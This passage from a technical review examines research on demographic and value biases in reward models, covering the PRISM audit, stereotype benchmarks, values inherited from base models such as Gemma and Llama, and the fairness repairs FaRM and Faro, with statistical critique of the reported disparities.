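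The scale of a model's rewards could also affect which groups it appears to agree with most. If a second group chose the four options 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the time, a reward model that gave every option the same score would have an alignment of 0.64 with this group and 0.83 with the first, because the first group is more divided. People with extreme political views probably agree with each other more on political questions than other people do, so their answers would be further from a flat distribution. If several of the seven models produced fairly flat distributions, they would rank the groups similarly for this reason alone.

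A simple control would be to calculate how well a model that scores every option equally aligns with each group, and check whether the groups rank in the same order. Elle could also rescale each model's scores to fit the whole population as well as possible before comparing groups. Counting how often a model's highest-scoring option is also the group's most common answer would give a measure that ignores scale.

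Elle argues that how reward models rank answers matters more than the absolute scores they give, because reward models with identical rankings will train identical language models. That holds when developers use the reward model only to pick the best of several answers. When they train with a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores matters too.

### What different groups ask for

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports three tests, which it calls probes, covering nine characteristics: age, gender, employment, education, marital status, English proficiency, religion, ethnicity and location. The first probe used PRISM's survey ratings of qualities such as creativity and safety, rather than reward models, to check whether groups want different things.

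Li and colleagues ran a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares groups by the ranks of their ratings, for each combination of characteristic and quality, with nine qualities in all. Of the 81 tests, 39 had p-values below 0.05, while about four would be expected by chance. Groups differed most on whether a model should reflect their values, with significant differences for every characteristic except English proficiency. They differed least on helpfulness, where only gender had a significant effect.

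Black and African participants rated creativity, diversity and personalisation as more important than other participants did, which Li and colleagues suggest may reflect a tradition of creative expression. But they also gave the language models' answers an average rating of 70, compared with 65 from white participants, so they may instead just use the upper end of a slider more often. That tendency would hardly show in the helpfulness ratings, because nearly everyone rated helpfulness close to the top.

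### Agreement with the choices of PRISM's raters

The second probe measured agreement rates directly. Li and colleagues turned the PRISM ratings into preference pairs, tested nine reward models (2 to 27 billion parameters) on them, and calculated the agreement disparity for each characteristic. The disparity ranged from 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points for religion and from 0.8 to 5.6 points for gender, depending on the reward model. They concluded that location, ethnicity and religion matter most.

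The disparity is the gap between the best and worst groups, so sampling error tends to make it grow with the number of groups, even if the reward model agrees equally with all of them. If every group has a true agreement rate of 65% and supplies 100 pairs, each measured rate has a standard error of 4.8 points. The average gap would then be about 5 points with two groups, 8 with three and 15 with ten. With ten groups and 1,000 pairs per group, it would still be almost 5 points.

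PRISM's religious groups include three Sikhs, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions. The three Sikhs had only 52 exchanges with the language models between them. The opening turn of a conversation gives up to six pairs and each later turn gives one, or about 2.5 pairs per exchange on average. Assuming 65% agreement in every group and independent pairs, one can estimate the disparity that chance would produce with the actual group sizes and compare it with the results of Li and colleagues:

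| Characteristic | Groups | People in smallest group | Disparity across nine models | Average disparity | Expected by chance | Models with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6 | 95 | 1.0–5.4 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Gender | 3 | 20 | 0.8–5.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Employment | 7 | 43 | 1.3–5.3 | 3.7 | 2 | 8 |
| Education | 8 | 3 | 2.5–6.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Marital status | 4 | 21 | 2.0–7.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 7 |
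| English proficiency | 5 | 5 | 4.2–11.1 | 7.7 | 3 | 4 |
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 7.8–16.1 | 11.6 | 7 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 3.5–8.4 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 9 |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 2.7–8.1 | 5.9 | 2 | 8 |

Chance alone would produce a disparity of about 7 points for religion, which is more than half the observed average. For education, chance would account for the entire observed disparity. The disparity for location is much smaller than for religion but is better evidence of a real difference, because the smallest location group has 43 people and the average disparity is nearly three times what chance would produce.

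The nine results for a characteristic are also not independent, because every reward model was tested on the same people's choices. For example, if the three Sikhs had unusual tastes, all nine disparities could be too large.

### What the p-values leave out

Li and colleagues also ran a chi-squared test for each model and characteristic, which accounts for group size. Some large disparities were not statistically significant. One reward model had a disparity of 5.7 points for education with a p-value of 0.77, and another had 10.1 points for religion with a p-value of 0.22. Of the 81 tests, 58 had p-values below 0.05, far more than the four expected by chance.

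But the chi-squared test assumes that all pairs are independent. Li and colleagues pooled all the pairs in each group and describe no adjustment for pairs that came from the same person. The average participant supplied roughly 48 pairs. If a reward model predicts some individuals better than others, one person's pairs tend to be right or wrong together. The variance of a group's agreement rate then grows by a factor of about

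$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two of a person's pairs. Even a correlation of 0.02 would nearly double the variance. In a test across three genders, a p-value of 0.013, which one of the nine models had, would rise to about 0.11. The smallest p-values for location, at around 10⁻²⁰, would stay far below one in a million. The strongest results for location and ethnicity would therefore probably survive a better test, while many of the weaker results might not.

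The six pairs from one set of four ratings aren't independent either. If someone rates A above B and B above C, they must also rate A above C. Researchers could deal with both problems by resampling people instead of pairs, which keeps each person's choices together.

Ties may also distort the rates. The paper's formula counts two equal ratings as a preference for the second answer, so on tied pairs even a good reward model should match the "choice" only about half the time. If a model's rate on untied pairs is 65%, its measured rate would be 63.5% for a group with ties in 10% of its pairs and 64.7% for a group with ties in 2%. The model could thus appear to work less well for raters who give many answers the top rating. Leaving out the ties would solve this.

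Li and colleagues also suggest that larger reward models tend to be fairer, but they warn that differences in training data may explain the pattern. The pattern does not hold for religion, where the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, had the largest disparity (16.1 points), and the smallest, with 2 billion, had the smallest (7.8 points).

Two of the models are built on Mistral 7B but were trained on different preference data. Their disparities for location were 8.1 and 5.1 points. This suggests that preference data affects the disparity, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

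### Answers written in a group's name

The third probe tested which groups' views score highest. Li and colleagues took questions from a set of 710 controversial topics, such as whether to legalise internet gambling, and had GPT-4o answer each as a member of a particular group in at most 50 words. A reward model then scored the answers. The paper gives one average per group and doesn't name the reward model that produced it. These were the highest and lowest averages for five characteristics:

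| Characteristic | Highest average scores | Lowest average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Female (−5.47), male (−5.57) | Non-binary (−6.02) |
| Religion | Non-religious (−6.33), agnostic (−6.36) | Folk religion (−7.22), Buddhist (−7.23) |
| Ethnicity | White (−5.47), Black (−5.79) | Middle Eastern (−6.00), Indigenous (−6.33) |
| Location | US (−5.30), Northern America (−5.34) | Middle East (−6.06), Latin America (−6.10) |
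| Employment | Full-time (−5.28), not seeking work (−5.37) | Student (−5.95), homemaker (−6.52) |

Only the differences between scores matter, so the negative signs have no meaning. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 0.55 between the female and non-binary answers means that about 63% of raters would be expected to choose the female one.

GPT-4o answered the same questions for every group, so differences in topic can't explain the gaps. But no member of any group wrote an answer or said whether GPT-4o had represented them fairly. A low score for the Buddhist answers could mean that the reward model gives lower scores to views Buddhists hold, or that GPT-4o writes stilted answers when told to be Buddhist. Announcing an identity at the start of an answer may also change the score by itself, since Kumar and colleagues found that self-introductions affect scores.

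Asking GPT-4o to answer from the standpoint of a religion, or of having none, seems to have lowered the score whatever the answer was. Even the non-religious answers averaged −6.33, well below every age group, whose averages ran from −5.37 to −5.64. To separate the effect of views from that of style, researchers could have GPT-4o argue the same position in each group's voice, or collect answers from real people.

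Li and colleagues attribute the high scores for North America and Europe to better access to language models there, and the high score for Asia (−5.44) to the number of Asian raters. But when they gave GPT-4o an Asian ethnicity instead of a location in Asia, the average score was −5.88, lower than the average for Black or Hispanic answers. If Asian raters had led the reward model to score Asian views highly, both scores should have been high.

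As a cross-check, Li and colleagues scored English versions of statements in CIVICS, a dataset of public statements about social issues by governments and other institutions. Italian statements averaged 2.24, German 1.83, French 1.68, Canadian 0.70 and Australian 0.65. The researchers took this as confirmation that reward models favour some regions. The scores do differ by country, but Canada came near the bottom, although Northern America had come near the top earlier. The Italian, German and French statements were also translations, and each country's institutions were writing about different policies, so the gaps could come from content or translation style.

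### Why the two studies favour different groups

Elle found that reward models agreed most with less-educated Americans from the South. In Li and colleagues' third probe, reward models gave the highest scores to answers written as if by non-religious, white, North American or European people. Both findings could be true of the same reward model.

The two studies measured different things. Elle's alignment is high when scores for short survey options are spread much like a group's answers, and it can favour groups whose members are divided. The third probe compares the scores of several short essays, which depend on the quality of the writing as well as the opinions expressed. A reward model could score survey options much as Southerners answer them and still score a fluent secular essay above an awkward religious one.

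The comparison groups also differ. OpinionQA covers only people in the US, so a good match with the South means a better match than with other Americans. The third probe compares North America with Africa or Latin America. A reward model that reflects American opinion in general, and Southern opinion slightly better, would fit both results.

The two studies' results on education and religion are closer than their headline findings suggest. GPT-4o's answers as someone who had only finished secondary school averaged −4.92, slightly higher than its answers as a university graduate (−5.06). Some religious groups ranked near the bottom in both studies.

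Finally, the studies had no reward models in common. Elle's models were older, and the two sets had different base models and preference data. Both differences can matter. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports that differences between base models persist even when the preference data are identical. Running both tests on the same reward models would show how much of the disagreement comes from using different measures.

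### Stereotypes about groups

A reward model could also favour stereotyped statements about a group, regardless of how it scores that group's opinions. Elle tested this with BBQ, a set of questions about people in short scenes. In one example, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell, unless an extra sentence says that the Christian confessed.

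Beaver never chose the "unknown" option, while the smaller Pythia model strongly favored it. When Elle removed that option, Beaver picked the right person only 45% of the time on questions where the scene made the answer clear, which is worse than a coin flip. Its low alignment with survey opinion may therefore reflect difficulty with multiple-choice questions more than differences in opinion.

Elle also used StereoSet, where each context has a stereotyped continuation, an anti-stereotyped one and an irrelevant one. UltraRM and the LLM-Blender reward model had done well on BBQ but favoured stereotypes here. Three weaker models chose all three continuations about equally often, so they may look unbiased only because they didn't follow the text.

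Newer reward models follow the text better but still favour some stereotypes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models, including 11 language models trained by direct preference optimisation or a similar method, and studied five strong ones closely. They first released the work in May 2026 as *Misaligned by Reward*. On StereoSet, Skywork-8B, a widely downloaded reward model, chose the anti-stereotyped continuation over the stereotyped one this often:

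| Type of stereotype | Share of anti-stereotyped choices |
|---|---|
| Gender | 36% |
| Profession | 42% |
| Race | 57% |
| Religion | 60% |
| All pairs | 49% |

The overall 49% looks neutral only because opposite biases cancel out. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the opposite. Skywork-8B avoided stereotypes about religious people more often than not, but a reward model can evidently do this and still give low scores to answers written from a religious standpoint, as in the third probe of Li and colleagues.

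Winogender, a second test of gender bias, compares sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she" for a technician. ArmoRM chose the female version 51% of the time, which is almost perfectly balanced, but on StereoSet it had favoured gender stereotypes more than any of the other four models. The tests measure different things, since a model can choose "he" and "she" equally often and still score a sentence higher when it describes women in a stereotyped way. An audit that uses only one of these tests could therefore easily miss a bias.

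One model, InternLM2-7B, seemed to avoid stereotypes overall, but this depended on the wording of the prompt. It preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant stereotyped one in 56% of pairs, compared with 5% to 13% for the other four models. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text, that figure fell to 13% and InternLM2-7B began to favour stereotypes slightly.

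Among the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, those with higher scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes (a rank correlation of 0.56) and religious ones (0.52), but not gender stereotypes (−0.37, which could be chance). The positive correlations disappeared among models built on the same family of base models, so improving a model's RewardBench score may not make it less biased.

### Telling a reward model what the user wants

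Elle used OpinionQA to test whether a single reward model can adapt to different users when the prompt includes information about them. The added text was a first-person description ("I was born as a female"), an instruction to answer as a member of the user's group, or a survey question about the trait with its answer. None of these reliably brought the scores closer to the group's opinions, and most models matched the groups better without them. The changes were statistically detectable but small, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15. On StereoSet, the added text made Beaver and the LLM-Blender model more likely to favour stereotypes and the DeBERTa model less likely.

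Pooled training gives a reward model little chance to learn what a particular group prefers. The model could learn this from prompts that mention the group, but only if members of that group judged the answers, and raters usually judge answers to other people's prompts.

A test is easier when the prompt states the preference itself, because the reward model doesn't have to guess what a group wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind, with 1,097 sets of four answers. Language models wrote the answers in four clearly different styles, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model wrote a prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, to test whether rewording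 changes the ranking.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and language models used as judges. The best ordered 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and ranked the right answer first among four 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A dedicated reward model built on Llama 3.1 ordered 63% of pairs correctly, while a related model trained by direct preference optimisation ordered 55% correctly.

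Language models asked to rate each answer separately could do worse than guessing. Qwen2.5-7B got only 44% of pairs right this way. The benchmark counts ties as errors, so a judge that often gives both answers the same rating would lose points even when it doesn't prefer the wrong one.

These results show that reward models use a stated preference, but not reliably. Given four answers, even the best model tested would choose one in the wrong style about half the time.

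The benchmark covers only preferences about style, and language models wrote both the prompts and the answers. Zhou and Li had two other language models check the quality, and inspected a random 20% of the sets by hand. They didn't ask people from different groups to choose between the answers, so the results can't show whose preferences a reward model would follow when a prompt doesn't indicate a preferred style. Real users often don't say what style they want, and those whose preferences differ most from a typical rater's would have to explain them most often.

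## Values that reward models inherit from their base models

When a prompt doesn't indicate what kind of answer the user prefers, a reward model still has to score one answer above another. Its defaults come partly from the raters' choices and partly, it seems, from the base model, which had already been trained on a huge amount of text. Reward models built on Google's Gemma tend to give relatively high scores to words about relationships, and those built on Meta's Llama to words about individual goals. In experiments published in 2026, this difference often remained even when the models were trained on identical preference pairs.

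### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search. Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, word fragments, emoji or bits of computer code. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 of them and Llama 3 about 128,000, few enough to test them all. The researchers give a reward model a prompt that asks for a one-word answer, score every token in the vocabulary as the answer, and identify the highest and lowest scorers. Because they test every token, they don't have to guess in advance which words might matter.

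Researchers had ten leading open reward models score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the ten on the same preference data but from different base models, Gemma and Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE", and "freedom" didn't make its top 20. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest at 3.36, with "LOVE" close behind at 3.25. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap predicts only a 53–47 split between raters in favor of "freedom". The two reward models therefore disagree much more about freedom than about love.

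Both also rank some words for minority groups near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of datasets meant to teach harmlessness. If so, the preference data caused this bias, and a different base model might not remove it.

### Agency and communion in ten reward models

In January 2026, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* extended the comparison from two words to whole categories of words. The researchers used a dictionary that psychologists compiled to measure two broad kinds of motive. Agency is the pursuit of individual goals, with words like "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion is forming and maintaining relationships, with words like "love", "family" and "friendship".

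The researchers gave the same ten reward models 54 prompts, 27 asking for the best thing and 27 for the worst. Each set of 27 combined three adjectives, three endings such as "ever" or "in the world", and three ways of requesting a single word. This variation tests whether the results depend on phrasing, but the prompts cover only two questions. For each prompt and reward model, the researchers ranked the dictionary's nouns by score and took the median rank of each category.

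Given a prompt for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt was for the worst thing. The reversal matters because a reward model that merely favoured familiar words about relationships would rank them highly under both prompts.

The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43, a little below the conventional 0.5 for a medium effect. If the results followed bell curves of equal width, a random result from the family that ranked a category higher would beat one from the other family about 61% of the time. The two families therefore overlap a lot, but they also differ in their top answers, which matter most when a policy is trained to maximize the score. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the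 Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. The Llama-based models' preference for agency is therefore relative to Gemma, since their top tokens still included more communion words than agency words.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity did not reverse when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so they may reflect a tendency to score certain words highly more than a moral view.

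Comparing existing reward models can't isolate the effect of the base model, because they also differ in size. Of the four Gemma-based models, three have 27 billion parameters and one has 2 billion, whereas all six Llama-based models have between 3 and 8 billion. When Christian and colleagues tried to explain why some of these ten models ranked tokens more similarly than others, similarity in RewardBench rank had a much larger coefficient (0.69) than a shared base model (0.05).

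### Tracing the difference to word probabilities

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* looks for the source of the difference in the language models themselves. It measures the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranks agency words higher and Gemma ranks communion words higher, and these preferences again reverse when the prompt asks for the worst thing. The pattern appears both in the versions trained to follow instructions, which serve as base models for reward models, and in the earlier versions that had only been through pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to continue text.

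The researchers then turned the difference between the two language models into a kind of reward. Rearranging the exact solution for training with a KL penalty gives the reward that would turn one model into the other:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $\pi_1$ is Gemma, $\pi_2$ is Llama, and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. The formula describes what a reward model would have to prefer for training to turn Gemma into Llama. It applies even if neither model was trained from the other.

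The raw log ratio gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would write. If Gemma gives a scrap of code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a million, the log ratio is 13.8. If Gemma gives "Freedom" 10% and Llama gives it 50%, the log ratio is only 1.6, although users would notice this difference and not the other. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ for Gemma and $q$ for Llama:

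$$\mathrm{MWLR} = \frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

This mixture-weighted log ratio is 0.48 for "Freedom" in the example and 0.000007 for the scrap of code.

To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer the positive prompts with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition". When the prompts had the same format as in training, those ten words got the ten highest scores.

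In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score (0.50) of more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" had the lowest (−0.39) apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size. This may be partly because larger models put more of their probability on their top answer, and a model that puts nearly all of it on "Love" has little left for "Freedom".

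### Training on identical preference pairs

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves, starting from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same preference pairs, Bradley-Terry loss and settings for both. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search for the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

In the main comparison, both models trained on Skywork, a public dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints, which covered 64,000 pairs (4,000 steps of 16 pairs each). It then stabilised without closing, narrowing little further over the rest of the first pass through the data and all of the second.

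Both models contributed to the early narrowing of the gap between them. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the Gemma-based model came to rank agency words like "choice" higher and communion words like "neighbors" lower. The Llama-based model shifted in the opposite direction, ranking "families" and "compromises" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower.

To see whether more data would close the gap, the researchers also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount did. They also tried Qwen2.5 3B as a base model, and examined two existing reward models with much more training data:

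| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely closed |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, with an added loss | More than 630,000 | Remains large |

The Qwen-based model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the others didn't narrow during training on Skywork, and may have widened. The figure of roughly 100,000 pairs therefore applies only to one pair of base models, one question and two kinds of value. The runs also used low-rank adaptation, which learns a small correction and leaves the original weights fixed. Training all the weights might have removed more of the inherited preference.

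The two reward models in the last row put "LOVE" and "freedom" first. Their developer used a method from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024). This method keeps the base model's last layer beside the new one that outputs scores, and adds a second loss to preserve the network's ability to generate text. According to the Gemma-based model's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, the developer then fine-tuned the result on the Skywork data.

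The added loss makes reward models more accurate on unfamiliar data. With 400,000 training pairs, it raised accuracy on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 73.4% to 79.8%. It may also preserve more of the base model's values, because it discourages changes to the features the network uses to produce text. If so, developers face a trade-off between accuracy on new prompts and independence from the base model. Nobody has trained the same base models on the same 630,000 pairs without the added loss, so the gap could persist for another reason.

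An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how much of a reward model's accuracy can come from its base model. They froze all of Gemma's existing weights and trained only a new output module on 400,000 pairs. The resulting model predicted 63.8% of the choices in a held-out set, compared with 72.1% when they trained the whole network. Guessing would get 50%, so the features Gemma already had were enough to achieve well over half of the full network's improvement over guessing.

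### Why more choices may leave inherited values alone

When the two answers in a training pair are similar, a reward model can fail to learn a new preference or to lose one it inherited from its base model. If both answers put equal emphasis on relationships, for example, the rater's choice doesn't change the inherited weight of that feature.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that the chosen and rejected answers in standard preference datasets express nearly identical values. They tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 language models took on 550 questions drawn from PRISM. Fine-tuning on example conversations changed these positions quickly. For one Llama model, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. Later preference training usually changed positions much less, although one algorithm raised support on climate questions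 by 27 points. When the researchers built preference pairs to differ in values, preference training could shift the models' positions, and the size of the shift depended on the algorithm.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found that the base model had a lasting influence when they tested politeness in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They asked language models to choose what someone would say in situations such as judging a friend's bad cake, and used the answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained eight models, covering every combination of two base models, two preference datasets and two algorithms. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model appeared to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm. Both experiments measured language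 models rather than reward models, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

A more representative set of raters may therefore not be enough to repair a reward model, because raters' choices can't remove a bias from pretraining if the answers they compare rarely bring it out. The amount of data matters too. PRISM's 27,000 comparisons fall in the range where the gap between Llama and Gemma persisted, while Community Alignment's 233,000 are more than twice the number that largely closed it. Community Alignment's answers are also deliberately varied, which should help, but no one has tested whether training on it removes inherited values.

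Developers could also consider values when choosing a base model, a choice they now make mostly for accuracy. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) reports that about half of the 30 highest-ranked reward models on RewardBench in December 2024 were built on Llama 3. In the paper's comparison of 40 base models, replacing Llama with the best alternative of similar size improved performance by between 3% and 14%. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 were consistently among the better alternatives. A developer who switched to Qwen for its accuracy could therefore unintentionally produce a reward model with a stronger preference for communion.

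### What one-word answers reveal about people

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares reward models with one another and doesn't test whether a preference for agency or communion matches that of any group of people, so its experiments don't show that either preference is wrong. A Gemma-based reward model's scores might better match the preferences of people who put family first, and a Llama-based one's those of people who value independence, but that is a guess. Even when the gap between two reward models closes, both could still match one group's preferences badly.

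Christian and colleagues came closest to comparing reward models with people in their 2025 paper. They used data from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts, from sliced bread to gravity. They had the ten reward models score more than 7,000 of the same items. The average rank correlation with the website's users was 0.29, which means that a reward model and the users put just under 65% of pairs in the same order. Two reward models agreed on about 78%. The item "Black people" ranked around 200th among the users and around 6,600th in the reward models' average ranking. However, the site's users are probably not representative of any population, and the researchers couldn't compare groups because they had no data on individual users.

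One-word answers are also a strange test for a reward model, since it learned from much longer ones. Some of the top tokens look like accidents. After training on Skywork, the Qwen-based model's highest-scoring answer was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word from legal disclaimers, and the Llama-based model's was "groot". A preference for "freedom" as a single word might have little effect on the score of a paragraph of advice, which also depends on accuracy, tone and length.

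The researchers reply that the results held across all 54 wordings, and that searching every token finds the true best and worst answers without the randomness of sampling. They also point to the 2025 paper, where high-scoring answers of several tokens, found with an optimisation method, showed similar patterns. One result for "What is the best thing ever?" included the words "authentic Love" and ended "Cheers friend!" But these longer answers were often ungrammatical, and Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't formally test their main hypotheses on them.

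Ordinary answers would make a better test. For the quarrel with a parent, researchers could write two equally good pieces of advice, one that stresses standing up for oneself and one that stresses keeping the relationship. Reward models trained on identical pairs from different base models could score both, and people from different groups could choose between them. That would show whether the inherited preference also appears in realistic text, and whether it makes the reward models agree more or less often with each group.

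## Repairs that build group fairness into the reward model

If a reward model gets some of its biases from its base model, better preference data may not remove them. Some researchers have therefore changed the training goal by adding a penalty for differences between groups. FaRM, from the 2025 audit by Li and colleagues, equalises the scores of answers written in different groups' names. Faro, from February 2026, limits how much better the model can predict one group's choices than another's. Neither paper reports how often the repaired model agreed with each group of people.

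### How FaRM pulls scores together

FaRM, short for Fair Reward Modeling, starts from a finished reward model:

1. GPT-4o answers controversial questions as a member of various groups, as it did in the audit.
2. The developers select pairs of answers to the same question that the reward model scores very differently.
3. They fine-tune the reward model to bring the two scores closer, with a penalty for moving its weights away from their original values.

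Training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a^1) - r_\theta(x,a^2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta^{(0)}\|^2$$

Here $a^1$ and $a^2$ are the answers written for two groups, $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\theta^{(0)}$ for the original ones. The developers choose $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, to set the balance. Because the loss squares the difference, a gap of 2 points adds 16 times as much to the loss as a gap of 0.5, so the largest gaps influence training most.

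The design has two practical advantages. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so their scores are on a common scale. Developers also don't need to know who their raters were.

However, the loss does not depend on which answer people prefer. If GPT-4o makes a factual error when it answers as a member of one group, FaRM still pulls that answer's score towards the score of the correct answer. The weight penalty protects the model's earlier training only indirectly, since small changes in the weights can still reverse many close rankings.

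Li and colleagues note that the model stays as it was when $\lambda = 1$, while the best solution when $\lambda = 0$ gives every answer the same score. This removes the gap completely but leaves a reward model that can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

Even a large reduction in the score gap can be meaningless. Multiplying every score by 0.4 would cut the average squared gap by 84% without changing the order of any two answers, so every group's agreement rate would stay the same. FaRM reduced the squared gap by about as much (83% and 85% in the two models tested), so the agreement rates matter more than the gap reduction.

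### What FaRM achieved and what it cost

Li and colleagues repaired two reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama. The agreement disparity in this table is the average over the nine characteristics in their PRISM audit, and the last four rows give accuracy on the categories of RewardBench:

| Measure | Gemma, before | Gemma, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement disparity (points) | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
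| Mean squared score gap | 0.534 | 0.078 | 2.671 | 0.447 |
| Chat | 94.4% | 88.8% | 91.6% | 81.8% |
| Hard chat | 40.8% | 37.8% | 84.9% | 73.9% |
| Safety | 49.9% | 45.4% | 92.7% | 87.5% |
| Reasoning | 76.4% | 71.1% | 94.5% | 86.1% |

The disparity fell by more than 40% in both models. Li and colleagues describe the loss in reward modelling performance as a compromise of 8%, but the Llama model's error rate almost doubled as its average accuracy fell from 90.9% to 82.3%.

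The benchmark scores in the Gemma columns may belong to a different model. Even before the repair, they are no better than guessing on safety and worse than guessing on hard chat. The disparity of 5.9 points matches that of a Gemma 2 reward model from the audit. That model was trained on the same preference data as the Llama model, which scored far higher in both categories.

A disparity can shrink because neglected groups gain or because favoured groups lose. Li and colleagues say that agreement improved for under-aligned groups and may have fallen slightly for some well-aligned ones, with a modest loss overall. They don't report any group's agreement rate after the repair, so readers can't check how much any group gained.

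The available figures leave it unclear whether the worst-served group gained. The Llama model's disparity shrank by 2.4 points on average. If the same two groups stayed at the top and bottom, a reduction of that size would have helped the worst-served group only if the best-served group lost less than 2.4 points. The model lost 8.6 points on average on RewardBench. If its agreement with the best-served group on PRISM fell by even a third as much, the worst-served group would have lost too.

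Sampling error also makes the final disparities hard to interpret. Because PRISM's groups are small, a reward model that agreed equally well with everyone would still show an average disparity of about 2.9 points by chance, based on the earlier estimates for the nine characteristics. The repaired models' disparities, 3.4 and 3.1 points, are close to that. But a reward model that chose at random between the responses in each pair would also have a disparity of about 3 points, because it would agree with each group roughly half the time. Disparity alone therefore can't distinguish the Llama model from a random one, though its benchmark scores show that it is far from random.

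Li and colleagues also tried several values of $\lambda$ and reported the model that did best on the test data, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they would on new data. It isn't obvious why equalising scores for answers that GPT-4o wrote should change how well a model predicts real people's choices. A useful control would be to shift the weights at random until accuracy fell by as much as it did with the fairness loss. If the disparity shrank just as much, the reduction couldn't be credited to the fairness loss.

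Li and colleagues present FaRM as a first step and a baseline for later methods. They leave open whether a policy trained with the repaired reward model would treat groups more fairly.

### The three constraints in Faro

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* proposes Faro, which still trains the reward model on people's choices. It minimises the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss subject to a fairness constraint, a limit on how much a chosen measure may differ between groups. Each preference pair has a sensitive attribute $S$, such as gender, that should not affect the result. It can also have an unrestricted attribute $U$, such as age, that is allowed to affect it.

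Let $p$ be the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model assigns to the choice that was actually made. Developers pick one of three constraints, each of which must hold for every two groups $i$ and $j$:

- **Demographic parity:** $\big|\mathbb{E}[p \mid S=i] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid S=j]\big| \le \gamma$
- **Equalized odds:** $\big|\mathbb{E}[p \mid S=i, Y=y] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid S=j, Y=y]\big| \le \kappa$ for $y = 0$ and $y = 1$, where $Y$ is 1 if the model ranks the chosen answer higher and 0 if it doesn't
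- **Counterfactual fairness:** $\big|\mathbb{E}[p \mid S=i, U=k] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid S=j, U=k]\big| \le \mu$ for every value $k$ of the unrestricted attribute

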